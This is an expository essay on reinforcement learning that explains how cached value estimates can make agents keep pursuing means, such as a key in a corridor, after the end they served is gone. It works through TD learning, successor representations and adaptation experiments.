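# How stored instrumental value comes to act like a terminal value in learning agents

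## What it means to store the value of a means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Most of its actions bring no immediate reward. A chess program, for example, is rewarded for winning, and its earlier moves matter only because they affect whether it wins. The agent therefore needs a way to rate situations that bring no reward themselves. A common solution is to store an estimate of the reward still to come from each situation and head for situations with high estimates. If the later reward disappears but the estimates don't change, the agent can keep seeking something that was only ever useful for getting that reward, and an observer might conclude that it wants the thing for its own sake.

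Philosophers and AI researchers distinguish instrumental value, the worth a state has because of what it leads to, from terminal or intrinsic value, the worth a state has for an agent as an end, whatever it leads to. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with a shopper who wants chocolate and pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket. After hearing on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, the shopper takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. The keys were desirable only as a way to get chocolate, so they lost their value when the supermarket had none left.

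Terminalization is the change by which something first pursued as a means comes to be pursued as an end. This doesn't happen to the shopper, and according to the essay, people rarely lose track of plans they devised themselves. But the shopper still has the whole plan in mind, including the reasons for it, while a learning agent often has only the plan's result.

### Reward, value and a corridor

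Reward is the signal that training treats as good in itself when it arrives, whether or not the trained agent has reward, or anything else, as an end of its own. A policy is the rule that maps an agent's situation to its action. Value is the total discounted future reward expected from a state or action under a given policy. Discounting multiplies a reward by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 now if it arrives after one step and 8.1 if it arrives after two.

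Adding up all future rewards separately for every state would be laborious, and a simple regularity makes it unnecessary. The value of a state equals the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state that comes after. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, r is the reward for moving from s to s′, and E is the average over random outcomes. For an agent that always acts optimally, the right-hand side uses the action that gives the highest average.

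Suppose an agent starts at the beginning of a small corridor, walks to a key, carries the key to a door, and takes a prize behind the door. Taking the prize gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other step gives no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| State | Reward on the next step | Discounted value of the next state | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |
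| Key | 0 | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Door | 10 | 0 (the episode ends) | 10 |

The key only opens the door, and reaching it earns no reward. Its value is correctly 9, almost as much as the prize, because value measures the discounted reward that lies ahead of an agent standing at the key.

But a 9 of this sort is easy to confuse with a reward of 9. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* avoids the confusion by describing an ideal decision-maker in which only outcomes have utility and only actions have expected utility, like two data types that a programming language does not allow to be mixed. This decision-maker has no instrumental values. They appear once a planner breaks a long route into stages, and even then the essay treats them only as an aid to computing plans efficiently, which the planner should discard wherever the regularity behind them fails. In a typical learning agent, reward and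 value are both ordinary numbers on the same scale, distinguished only by their roles in the program.

### From a cache to a trained network

Caching means storing the result of a computation or slow request so that it can be looked up the next time. Web browsers, for example, keep a copy of a page so that they need not fetch it again on a second visit. *HTTP Caching*, an internet standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, sets out when a cache may reuse such a copy. Every stored response has an age and a freshness lifetime. Once the age exceeds the lifetime, the response is stale, and the cache will normally check with the origin server before using it. If the cache cannot reach the server, it may in some circumstances serve the stale copy anyway.

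A browser stores its copy of a page with an expiry date and an address to check the copy against, but the 9 stored at the key has no expiry date and no pointer to the prize.

The essay *Coherence of Caches and Agents* treats an agent's value function as a cache of instrumental value and uses a game to show why such a cache is useful. A player starts with a whole number between 0 and 99 and, on each of ten turns, changes it using one of four operations, such as adding 2 or subtracting 1. The score depends only on the final number. There are just over a million possible sequences of operations, but a table of the best score still reachable from each number at each turn needs only about a thousand entries. A player with this table can choose each move by finding the reachable number with the highest entry.

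The same essay describes a way to check such a table for errors. Each entry must equal the best entry reachable on the next turn, so a program can check a few entries without looking at the rest. This check is the same whatever the final scores are, because the scores enter only at the last turn. In the corridor, likewise, the start's 8.1 is 0.9 times the key's 9, which is 0.9 times the door's 10, and both equations still hold after someone has removed the prize. The only mismatch is at the door, where the stored value is 10 and the actual value is 0. An agent that compared its stored values for the start, the key and the door with one another would find no error.

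A table also covers only the states written into it. Amortization avoids this limitation by training a function once, which can then handle many later cases with little computation, including cases that never came up in training. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, explains the term as spreading the computation needed to solve a problem over many instances of it. In one of the tutorial's examples, which uses a model of handwritten digits, solving a batch of 1,024 optimization problems from scratch takes 8 seconds, while a trained network predicts solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Similarly, a policy network in robotics maps the robot's state to a motor command.

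Amos calls a model "fully amortized" only if it does not access the objective when it produces an answer. A semi-amortized model keeps accessing the objective while it works. Suppose developers train a fully amortized network on thousands of corridors in which keys open doors to prizes. The network may well rate a key highly in a new corridor, but it does not look up what that key opens when it produces the rating.

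*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, applies the same division to agents. Model-based agents choose actions by using a model of the world to work out the consequences. Model-free agents choose by stored values or action tendencies, which they update using reward, so they repeat and generalise behaviour that led to reward in the past. Many strong systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo, for instance, searches ahead through possible moves but relies on learned estimates to guide the search and cut it short.

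### The thesis in three steps

The argument that stored instrumental value comes to act like terminal value runs as follows.

1. Agents with limited time and computation store instrumental value, because working it out afresh for every decision costs too much.
2. What they store omits the reason. It is a number, a habit or a trained policy without provenance, that is, without a record of which rewards and which path made the value high.
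3. The agent therefore pursues the means as if it were an end.

Neuroscience offers good evidence that agents can store the value of a means without the reasons for it. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews decades of experiments on how animals and people choose. It describes planning as building and searching a tree of possible futures, which soon demands unrealistic amounts of processing and working memory as the tree deepens. Model-free control avoids this search by using values cached from past rewards, but those values are "divorced from the outcomes that they predict". If an outcome loses its worth, a model-free controller can learn this only through direct experience.

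The inference to "as if it were an end" is less secure. In the unchanged corridor, an agent with a stored 9 at the key walks to the key and then leaves for the door, since 10 is more than 9. An agent that had the key as its only end would have no reason to move on. An agent can therefore store a high value for the key and still treat it as a stop on the way to something better, and the two agents behave alike only until they have the key. The inference also depends on whether the agent can recompute the value it has stored. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes instrumental value as a shortcut that sometimes fails, at which point one has to "toss away the cached value" and compute the expected utility directly. An agent that reliably does this will not mistake a means for an end for long. The thesis is more convincing for agents that cannot do it, or do not notice that they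 should.

### Three grades of persistence

If we remove the prize from the corridor and change nothing else, an agent that acts on its old stored values will still fetch the key and carry it to the door. What happens after that can vary greatly, so it helps to distinguish three grades.

Grade one is a stale value, which was right when the agent learned it and is wrong now, but which experience will correct. The agent opens the door, receives 0 where it had stored 10, and lowers the door's value. The learning rule uses each state's value to adjust the one before it, so over further visits the correction spreads back to the key and the start. The agent does pursue the key in the meantime, but only because its stored values are slow to update, and it eventually stops.

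In grade two, a means is as-if terminal because nothing corrects its stored value. "As-if terminal" describes behaviour. The agent still pursues the means where it no longer serves its end, and the term leaves open what inside the agent is responsible. The stored numbers may be exactly the same as before. They may go uncorrected because the developers switched learning off when they released the agent, or because the agent's habits keep it away from the places where it would discover the error.

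A recent experiment with a language model resembles the corridor case. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate grids written out as text. When a locked door blocked its way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. On grids with two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the key made no difference. It also reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

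This behaviour is as-if terminal, but mild. With the door gone, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and more than 97% of its moves were optimal. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the prompt explained what keys and doors do, and the model's training text presumably contains many games in which picking up keys is a good idea. Either could draw the model to keys without any stored value for keys in these grids.

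Grade three is a means that the agent treats as an end when it plans. Such an agent has a model of the corridor and correctly represents that the door leads to nothing. It still works out how to get the key, finds another route if someone blocks the usual one, and gives up other rewards to have it. If the planner recomputes everything from rewards, an outdated value stored for the key cannot explain this behavior. The key itself must have become part of what the planner counts as good. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary learning ever turns a stored value into an end in this way.

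Designers can cause this by accident if they include the value of a means in the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove for a simple three-state environment that mixing even a little value into the reward can make it optimal to stay at the means forever. To see why in the corridor, suppose that the agent can wait at the key as long as it likes, and that a designer adds a reward of 1 for each step it waits there. Waiting forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, while going on to the prize is worth 9. A competent planner therefore stays at the key, and better planning only makes it more certain to do so.

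### Why this matters for AI systems

Training can leave an agent pursuing as ends things its designers wanted only as means. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream because she cares about her health, and may dislike the taste. An assistant that learns from her choices and concludes that she enjoys vegetables will keep cooking them when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream. Through a reward function inferred from her behaviour, the assistant has come to treat Alice's means as an end.

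Developers usually train current language models in several stages with different objectives, which raises a related concern that a model may keep what it learned in an early stage after the reason for teaching it is gone. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with small agents in mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of it to reach a different object, with 3 million steps per stage. They then placed the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. Shapes and colours that had mattered in the first stage still had some influence on which object the agents reached first after the second stage, even when they were not part of the second goal.

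The preferences were also fairly consistent. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the remaining attraction was more than random wandering. But the first object in these experiments was itself the source of reward in its stage, never a means to something else. The result is therefore evidence about how long agents keep pursuing an object after its reward has gone, but it leaves open whether they would keep pursuing a key as they do a red cross.

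## How temporal-difference learning stores value without its source

The corridor's true values of 8.1, 9 and 10 come from solving the Bellman equation, which requires complete knowledge of the layout. A learning agent starts without this knowledge and has to estimate the values by walking the corridor. The usual method is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects the estimate for each position by comparing it with the estimate for the next.

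Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explains temporal-difference (TD) learning with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday and compares each forecast with the actual weather. A TD learner compares each forecast with the next day's. If Monday's forecast is a 50% chance of rain and Tuesday's is 75%, then on Tuesday, four days before anyone knows whether it will rain, the TD learner raises its forecast for days like Monday. It can then discard Monday's forecast, which the conventional learner has to keep until Saturday.

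### The update, term by term

The simplest version is TD(0). After each step from a state s to the next state s′, the agent makes one change:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the stored value estimate for the state the agent has just left, r is the reward it received for that step, and γV(s′) is the discounted estimate for the state it has just reached. The sum r + γV(s′) is the target, which estimates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from a single step. Subtracting V(s) from the target gives the prediction error, which is positive when the target is higher than the stored estimate. The learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the error the agent corrects in one update. If α is 0.5, the estimate moves halfway to the target.

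Sutton points out that this formula is almost the same as the standard rule for learning from known outcomes, except that it uses the next prediction in place of the actual outcome. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping, and it is why a stored value can end up so far from the reward behind it.

Suppose the agent starts with all its values at 0, uses a learning rate of 0.5, and updates each state as it leaves.

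| | Start | Key | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After trip 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After trip 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After trip 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After trip 10 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| True value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first trip, the steps to the key and the door bring no reward and lead to states with a value of 0, so there is no error to correct. When the agent then takes the prize, the error at the door is 10, and the door's value rises by half of that.

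On the second trip, the agent leaves the key and arrives at a door that now has a value of 5. The target for the key is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the key's value moves halfway there, to 2.25. The start's value stays at 0 because the key still had a value of 0 when the agent reached it. On the third trip, the start's value rises to half of 0.9 × 2.25, and the key's value moves halfway from 2.25 to its new target of 6.75.

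Value therefore spreads backward from the prize, one state per trip, and the reward enters the calculation only at the door. The key's value rose on the second trip, before the agent reached the prize again, only because the door had a stored value of 5. If someone had removed the prize after the first trip, the key's value would still have risen to 2.25, and only later trips would have lowered it.

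### What the number leaves out

After each update, the agent discards the reward, the next state and the error, and keeps only the new V(s). This is a large part of the method's appeal. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, note that such a learner can eventually choose optimally without knowing how its environment works. But the agent ends up with a value of 9 for the key and no record of where that value came from.

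Different corridors can give the key the same value of 9. Suppose that in a second corridor the agent finds a coin worth 4.5 between the key and the door, and another worth 5 behind the door. The key is then worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. In a third corridor, the room behind the door holds a prize worth 20 in the morning and nothing in the afternoon. If the agent makes half its trips in the morning and its states don't include the time of day, the door is worth 10 on average and the key is again worth 9. Given enough trips and a small enough learning rate, the agents in all three corridors will store roughly the same value for the key.

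The agents should react differently to news, but they can't work out how from the stored value of 9 alone. If someone permanently empties the room behind the door, the key's correct value falls to 0 in the original corridor but only to 4.5 in the one with the coins. An agent in the corridor with the morning prize would benefit from knowing that its key is worth 18 before noon and nothing after.

Temporal-difference learning also doesn't store how much experience produced a value. The key has a value of 2.25 after two trips down the original corridor, but an agent that received 4.5 on leaving the key would store the same 2.25 after a single trip. Keramati and colleagues' model of animal habits addresses this by storing a probability distribution for each value. The spread of the distribution reflects how uncertain the value is, but the distribution still doesn't show where the value came from.

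Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give an example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up has a value of 3.26 and going down 3.52. The values are close, although one comes from a single large reward at the end and the other from a series of small ones. To show this difference, the researchers have the network predict the next several rewards separately. It would give 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for the route down, and four zeros and then 3.26 for the route up. Adding up either list gives the ordinary value, but the list cannot be recovered from that value.

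*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) similarly proves that, after training, no general method can recover which outcomes a conventional agent was trying to bring about. For this information to be available later, the agent must store it while it learns.

Some stored values don't come from an agent's own experience. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* notes that people can instill values in one another directly, by talking. Someone who hears that broccoli is healthy may come to value it highly without having noticed a benefit.

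### Representations that keep more of the source

In several well-known methods, the agent stores more than one number per state. These methods keep different things separate, so they differ in which changes the agent can take into account without new trips.

The oldest of them is the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. For every state, the agent stores how often it expects to be in each other state later on, with later visits discounted. It stores the reward available in each state separately. Value is then expected future occupancy multiplied by current reward, summed over all states:

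V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the discounted number of visits to s′ that the agent expects starting from s, and R(s′) is the reward for leaving s′. In the corridor, an agent at the start expects 1 visit to the start, 0.9 to the key and 0.81 to the door. The rewards are 0, 0 and 10, so the start is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, as before. But if the agent learns that the prize is gone, it can change the 10 to 0, and all three values drop to 0 the next time it computes them.

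The agent learns these expected visits with the TD rule, using visits in place of rewards, so they are also a cache. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the consequences in simulated mazes. In one test, the agent first explored a maze at random. The researchers then repeatedly placed it on a square with a reward, without letting it walk there. When they returned it to the start, it immediately took the shortest path to the reward, which an ordinary TD learner could not do.

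In another test, the researchers blocked the agent's usual route and let it discover the barrier only from the square next to it. The agent corrected the expected visits for that square but not for the squares leading up to it, and it still headed for the barrier when it set out from the start. No choice of learning rate or other parameters fixes this. Similarly, if a new wall blocks our corridor just after the key, an agent that learns of the wall while standing at the key will still store 0.81 expected visits to the door for the start and compute a value of 8.1 there.

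The expected visits also depend on the policy the agent was following when it learned them. If it always walked past a side room, its expected number of visits to that room is 0, and a reward of 100 placed there adds nothing to the value of the start. People seem to have similar difficulties. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports experiments in which people struggled to revise their choices when transitions or policies changed, which the experimenters described as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

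Storing a number for every pair of states soon becomes expensive, since a world with 1,000 states needs a million of them. Successor features reduce the cost by describing each step with a short list of features and predicting the discounted total of each feature. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that reward is a weighted sum of such features:

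r = φ · w, and therefore Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Here φ (phi) is the list of features, w is the weight of each in the reward, ψ (psi) is the stored feature totals, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. In one of the paper's examples, a producer has a stable production line but faces varying prices. The agent stores how much of each good a policy will produce, and when prices change it multiplies the same quantities by the new prices.

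Barreto and colleagues also show how an agent can combine old policies into a new one when the reward changes. If the agent has stored feature totals for several policies, it can evaluate them all under the new reward weights and, in each state, take the action with the highest value under any of those policies. If the stored totals are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every old one, though it may not be the best possible. The guarantee holds only if the environment otherwise stays the same.

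*Successor Feature Representations* (2021) argues that requiring reward to be a weighted sum of features limits the method's practical use. Barreto and colleagues had argued that the requirement excludes no reward function, because the reward itself can be one of the features. That is correct, but an agent whose only feature is reward stores just ordinary values. The choice of features determines which sources of value the agent can later tell apart.

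Reward decomposition instead keeps a separate value for each type of reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes an agent that receives its reward split into types, learns a value for each, and chooses the action with the highest total. Researchers first used this to speed up learning and later to explain decisions. One method in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two actions type by type, so a user can see, for instance, that the agent accepted less of one type of reward to get more of another.

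Such an agent can also respond to changes in its needs if its weights are adjustable. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that animals learn separate values for rewards such as food, water and salt, and weight them by current need. They apply this to an experiment in which rats learned that one lever signalled sugar juice and another signalled unpleasantly salty water. After an injection that mimicked severe salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced, they approached the salt lever immediately. An ordinary TD learner would have kept avoiding that lever until it had tasted the salt while deprived. A learner with a separate salt value can approach the lever immediately because it only has to change that value's weight.

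This also takes little memory. In a 6 × 6 grid with three types of object, Millidge and colleagues' model stores 108 numbers, against 1,296 for the successor representation, and the two perform about equally well. However, someone has to specify the reward types in advance, and the separate values record the type of a reward but not its location. Suppose the prize in our corridor consists of food worth 6 and gold worth 4, so that the key's stored values are 5.4 for food and 3.6 for gold. The agent can drop the 5.4 at once if it loses its appetite, but if someone removes the food from this room while the agent is still hungry, the stored 5.4 will be wrong.

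A full world model, which model-based agents use to plan, stores the most information. It records where each action leads and what reward it brings, one step at a time. Once the agent has learned that the prize is gone or the path is blocked, it can take this into account from anywhere in the corridor. But it must search or run repeated calculations each time it makes a decision, while the other methods need only a lookup or a weighted sum.

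| What the agent stores | If the prize loses its worth | If a path closes | Storage for S states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per state | Needs new trips | Needs new trips | S numbers |
| A value per reward type | Adjusts at once if the whole type loses its worth | Needs new trips | S × the number of types |
| Successor representation | Adjusts at once | Needs new trips | S² |
| Successor features | Adjusts at once if the features single out the prize | Needs new trips | S × the number of features, for each policy |
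| World model | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once | Every one-step transition and reward |

The table assumes that the agent has learned of the change at the place where it happened. "New trips" are walks that start further back and reach that place.

### What a consistency check can find

An agent that stores only values could still try to catch errors by checking those values against one another. John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* calls a table of values coherent when all its neighbouring entries agree.

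Wentworth argues that a coherent table is correct throughout if its final entries also match the terminal utility, meaning what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. Coherence alone is, in his words, "a property of the environment, not the agent's specific goals". A table's neighbouring entries can therefore all be consistent with each other and still reflect a goal that no longer exists, as in the corridor once someone removes the prize.

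*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves a closely related result about learning from limited data. If the data lack even one relevant transition, infinitely many wrong sets of values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the data that remain. The paper's example has two states and no reward, so both true values are 0. The data contain only the step from the first state to the second. The first state can then have any value C and still satisfy the equation, provided the second has the value C/γ. If C is 9 and γ is 0.9, the values are 9 and 10, the same as those stored for the key and the door in our corridor after someone has removed the prize. The missing transition is the one through the door, where the agent would find that the prize is gone.

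Even with complete data, the mismatch between neighbouring states' values can be small when the values themselves are far off. If every value is too high by the same amount, most of the error cancels when the agent compares one state with the next. At a discount factor of 0.99, values that are all 100 too high produce a mismatch of 1. Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem on standard benchmarks. The method that directly minimised these mismatches had the smallest ones, but its value estimates were less accurate than those of a method with larger mismatches.

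A large mismatch is also hard to interpret. Suppose the agent has discovered that the room is empty and has lowered the door's value to 0, but still stores 9 at the key and 8.1 at the start. The key now fails the check, since nothing after it has any value. But the table would be consistent if leaving the key itself brought a reward of 9. In a reply to a reader, Wentworth shows that for any table of values, one can work backwards to a set of rewards along the way that would make it correct. He therefore restricts his argument to agents that care only about the final outcome, for which a mismatch does reveal a mistake.

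An agent that is partway through learning that the prize has gone could therefore have the same three values, 8.1, 9 and 0, as an agent that is rewarded for the key itself. Further trips would distinguish them, because the key's stored value would fall in the agent that gets no reward there.

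## What happens to stored values when rewards or surroundings change

The time needed to correct a stored value depends on the learning rate and the state's distance from the missing reward. Suppose an agent has learned the corridor's true values of 8.1, 9 and 10, and the prize then becomes worthless. The agent still has a learning rate of 0.5 and still updates each state's value as it leaves that state. At the start it can also take a side door worth 5, so it enters the corridor only if the stored value of entering is higher than 5.

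| | Entering at the start | Key | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| After trip 1 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| After trip 2 | 8.10 | 6.75 | 2.50 |
| After trip 3 | 7.09 | 4.50 | 1.25 |
| After trip 4 | 5.57 | 2.81 | 0.63 |
| After trip 5 | 4.05 | 1.69 | 0.31 |

On the first trip the agent finds nothing behind the door, but this lowers only the door's value. When it sets out again, the key still has a value of 9, so there is no error to correct at the start. The value of entering doesn't begin to fall until the third trip, and it drops below 5 only after the fifth. The agent therefore makes five useless trips and passes up the side door each time.

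A planner that already knows the prize is worthless makes no useless trips. If it has to find out for itself, it makes one, even if it learns about rewards as slowly as the other agent. After that visit, it estimates the prize at 5 and computes a value of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 for entering. The other agent took five trips to reach that value.

The delay grows steadily with distance. With a learning rate of 0.5, the door loses half its value after one trip, the key after three and the start after five. A state k steps before the door takes 2k + 1 trips to lose half its value, so a state 50 steps back takes 101. A lower learning rate makes the delay longer, and at 0.1 the agent in our corridor would make 23 useless trips before it tried the side door. Some versions of TD learning shorten the delay by passing each error back over several states at once.

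### Values that stay wrong

Once the agent switches to the side door, it stops correcting the corridor's values. The stored value of entering stays at 4.05, although the corridor no longer leads to a reward. If the side door's value later falls to 3, the agent will make a sixth unrewarded trip down the corridor, which lowers the value of entering to 2.78. If the side door had been worth 9 all along, the agent would have had no reason to enter the corridor after the change, and the value of entering would have stayed at 8.1.

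Occasional random actions during training can take an agent back to such places and slowly correct their values. But stale values also make it harder to discover improvements elsewhere. *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022) describes simulations in which a reward moved to a new location. The model-free agents kept returning to the old location for many episodes, which made them much less likely to find the new one.

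If developers switch off learning at release, the learning rate is in effect 0, and the stored value will still be 8.1 when the agent starts its thousandth trip.

### Changed rewards and changed routes

Suppose instead that the prize keeps its worth but a new wall just after the key ends each trip there. The value of entering is 8.10 after the first trip, 6.08 after the second and 4.05 after the third. The agent makes three useless trips instead of five because the error arises one step closer to the start. The door's value stays at 10, which is correct because the prize is still behind it.

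An agent that stores only values needs new trips after either change, one with a successor representation needs them only after the wall, and one with a full world model needs none. Russek and colleagues stress that stored values and planning differ in kind, so faster learning would not remove the difference.

People fall somewhere in between. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes a 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues, in which participants learned two chains of states, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. The experimenters then swapped the rewards for half of the participants, and swapped which states led to which reward for the other half. Both groups saw only the later part of each chain before choosing between the two starting states. Participants adjusted partly to the swapped routes, but significantly better to the swapped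 rewards.

The review *Predictive representations* (2024) cites a further test that counts against the explanation that people plan with a full model and merely learn more slowly about routes than about rewards. The experimenters changed only a reward, but the change made a different action best partway along the route. People did about as badly as with changed routes, though a planner would have found this no harder than any other change of reward. A successor representation would have trouble with it, because its predictions of future visits are based on the agent continuing to make its old choices.

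### Planning agents that failed to adapt

If a world model can handle both kinds of change, agents that learn one should have little trouble with stale values. To test this, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues devised the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test in *The LoCA Regret* (2020), based on neuroscience experiments.

The test environment has two end points, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. The agent first trains everywhere and learns to head for the larger reward from most places. The researchers then cut that reward to 1 and keep the agent in a small area around it, where it can discover the cut but gets no new experience of anywhere else. Finally, they place it midway between the two end points and record how often it goes to the one with the reward of 2. The LoCA regret is the sum of its failures over any further training it needs, so an agent that switches immediately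 has a regret of 0.

In a small grid, a planner that recalculated all its values at every step scored 0, even with a tenth of the usual learning rate. Two standard model-free methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, scored about 14,900 and 39,500. A planner that used the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current state scored 1,700.

Regret also rose sharply with the number of steps the model predicted in a single jump. It was about 1,700 for one step, 24,900 for two and 34,800 for five. Where an agent will be in five steps depends on what it does in between, so a five-step model stores the agent's old behaviour along with the layout. Without the earlier training, the five-step agent learned the task fastest, so predicting five steps at once helped it learn a fixed task but made it worse at adapting.

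Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model and had achieved record results on Atari games. On a simple task with an underpowered car on a hill, MuZero's best regret was about 2,200, against 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free method. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa but still needed retraining.

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test to pass or fail and gave it to two other well-known planning agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2. Each agent controlled a jointed arm that could reach for either of two targets, and both failed the test.

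The reason was the replay buffer, a store of past experience on which these agents train their models. While the buffer still held experience from before the change, DreamerV2's model kept overestimating the reduced reward. The model learned the new reward correctly when the researchers cleared the buffer at the moment of the change, but it forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neural networks tend to lose what they have learned about places that no longer appear in their training data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

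An agent with a world model can do worse than one without. In Wan and colleagues' grid experiments, Sarsa, which has no world model, kept going to the old end point and collected the reward of 1, while two of the model-based learners mostly moved back and forth and collected no reward.

Later work showed that planning agents of this kind can pass this test. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found that DreamerV2 with a large ordinary buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 where the true reward was now 1. The other target gave a reward of 2, so an agent planning with this model would still choose the wrong one. PlaNet and DreamerV2 both adapted when they discarded old experience only if it was close to new experience. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning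 Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) made agents adapt faster by using separate parts of the model for different regions, including in tests with noisy rewards and slippery ground.

The early failures therefore reflect how developers built and trained these agents, and they don't show that planning itself is limited. But the successes come from small tasks. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues used an arm task in which a target was only about 25 actions away, and they caution that their method may not be enough for larger problems.

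### Goals that outlast a training stage

In the LoCA test, the reward changes while the agent is training on one task, whereas in Brown and Young's maze experiments it changed between two training stages. Brown and Young trained 96 two-stage agents from 12 single-stage ones and tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. The scores were 89.73% accurate on held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

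An agent that trained on a blue diamond in the first stage and a red cross in the second still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young also found that two-stage agents whose first goal had a given colour or shape valued that feature much more at the end than otherwise similar agents whose first goal lacked it.

They explain this with a simple model in which each colour and shape has a score and an object's value is the sum of its two scores. Training on an object raises those scores until the sum reaches a set level. Suppose the level is 2, all scores begin at 0 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond a score of 1 each. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross a score of 1 each but doesn't change the scores for blue and diamond, so the blue diamond is still worth 2.

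If the second object is a red diamond, it already has a value of 1 from its shape. Training adds only 0.5 to each of its features, so diamond ends at 1.5 and red at 0.5. Without the first stage, red would have reached 1. Likewise, when the two goals shared a feature, the real agents valued that feature more and the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

A version of the model that used only an agent's last training stage predicted the preferred object in 77% of pairs, compared with 88% for the version that used the full training history. These figures cover a larger set of 298 agents, some of which also trained with a distracting second object in the maze.

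In the two-stage comparison, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal. The agents could not reach the old object and learn that it no longer gave a reward, so training had little opportunity to lower its value. Similarly, an agent that has switched to the side door has no opportunity to correct the value it stored for the corridor.

The first object was itself rewarded, so the experiment cannot show whether a means can turn into an end. To test that, researchers could train agents to fetch a key that earns no reward itself but opens the way to one, continue training in mazes without keys or doors, and then see whether the agents still go out of their way for a key. Brown and Young also used a single network design and learning algorithm, and trained each agent only once.

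### When networks become harder to change

A value can also persist because the network has become worse at learning. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) defines it as "the gradual decline in an agent's ability to adapt to new information" and notes that its precise cause is still unknown.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links it to two changes in the network. The first is that the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, grow larger. An update of the same size then changes the network's behaviour less, which amounts to a lower learning rate. In our corridor, lowering the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the number of useless trips from 5 to 23. The second is a change in the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the network's errors respond to small adjustments of the weights.

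The effect varies a good deal with the task. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks and added varying amounts of noise to the agents' observations and actions. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training. Noise could speed it up in harder tasks but helped preserve plasticity in easier ones. In the most difficult noisy settings, the main problem was unstable TD learning rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

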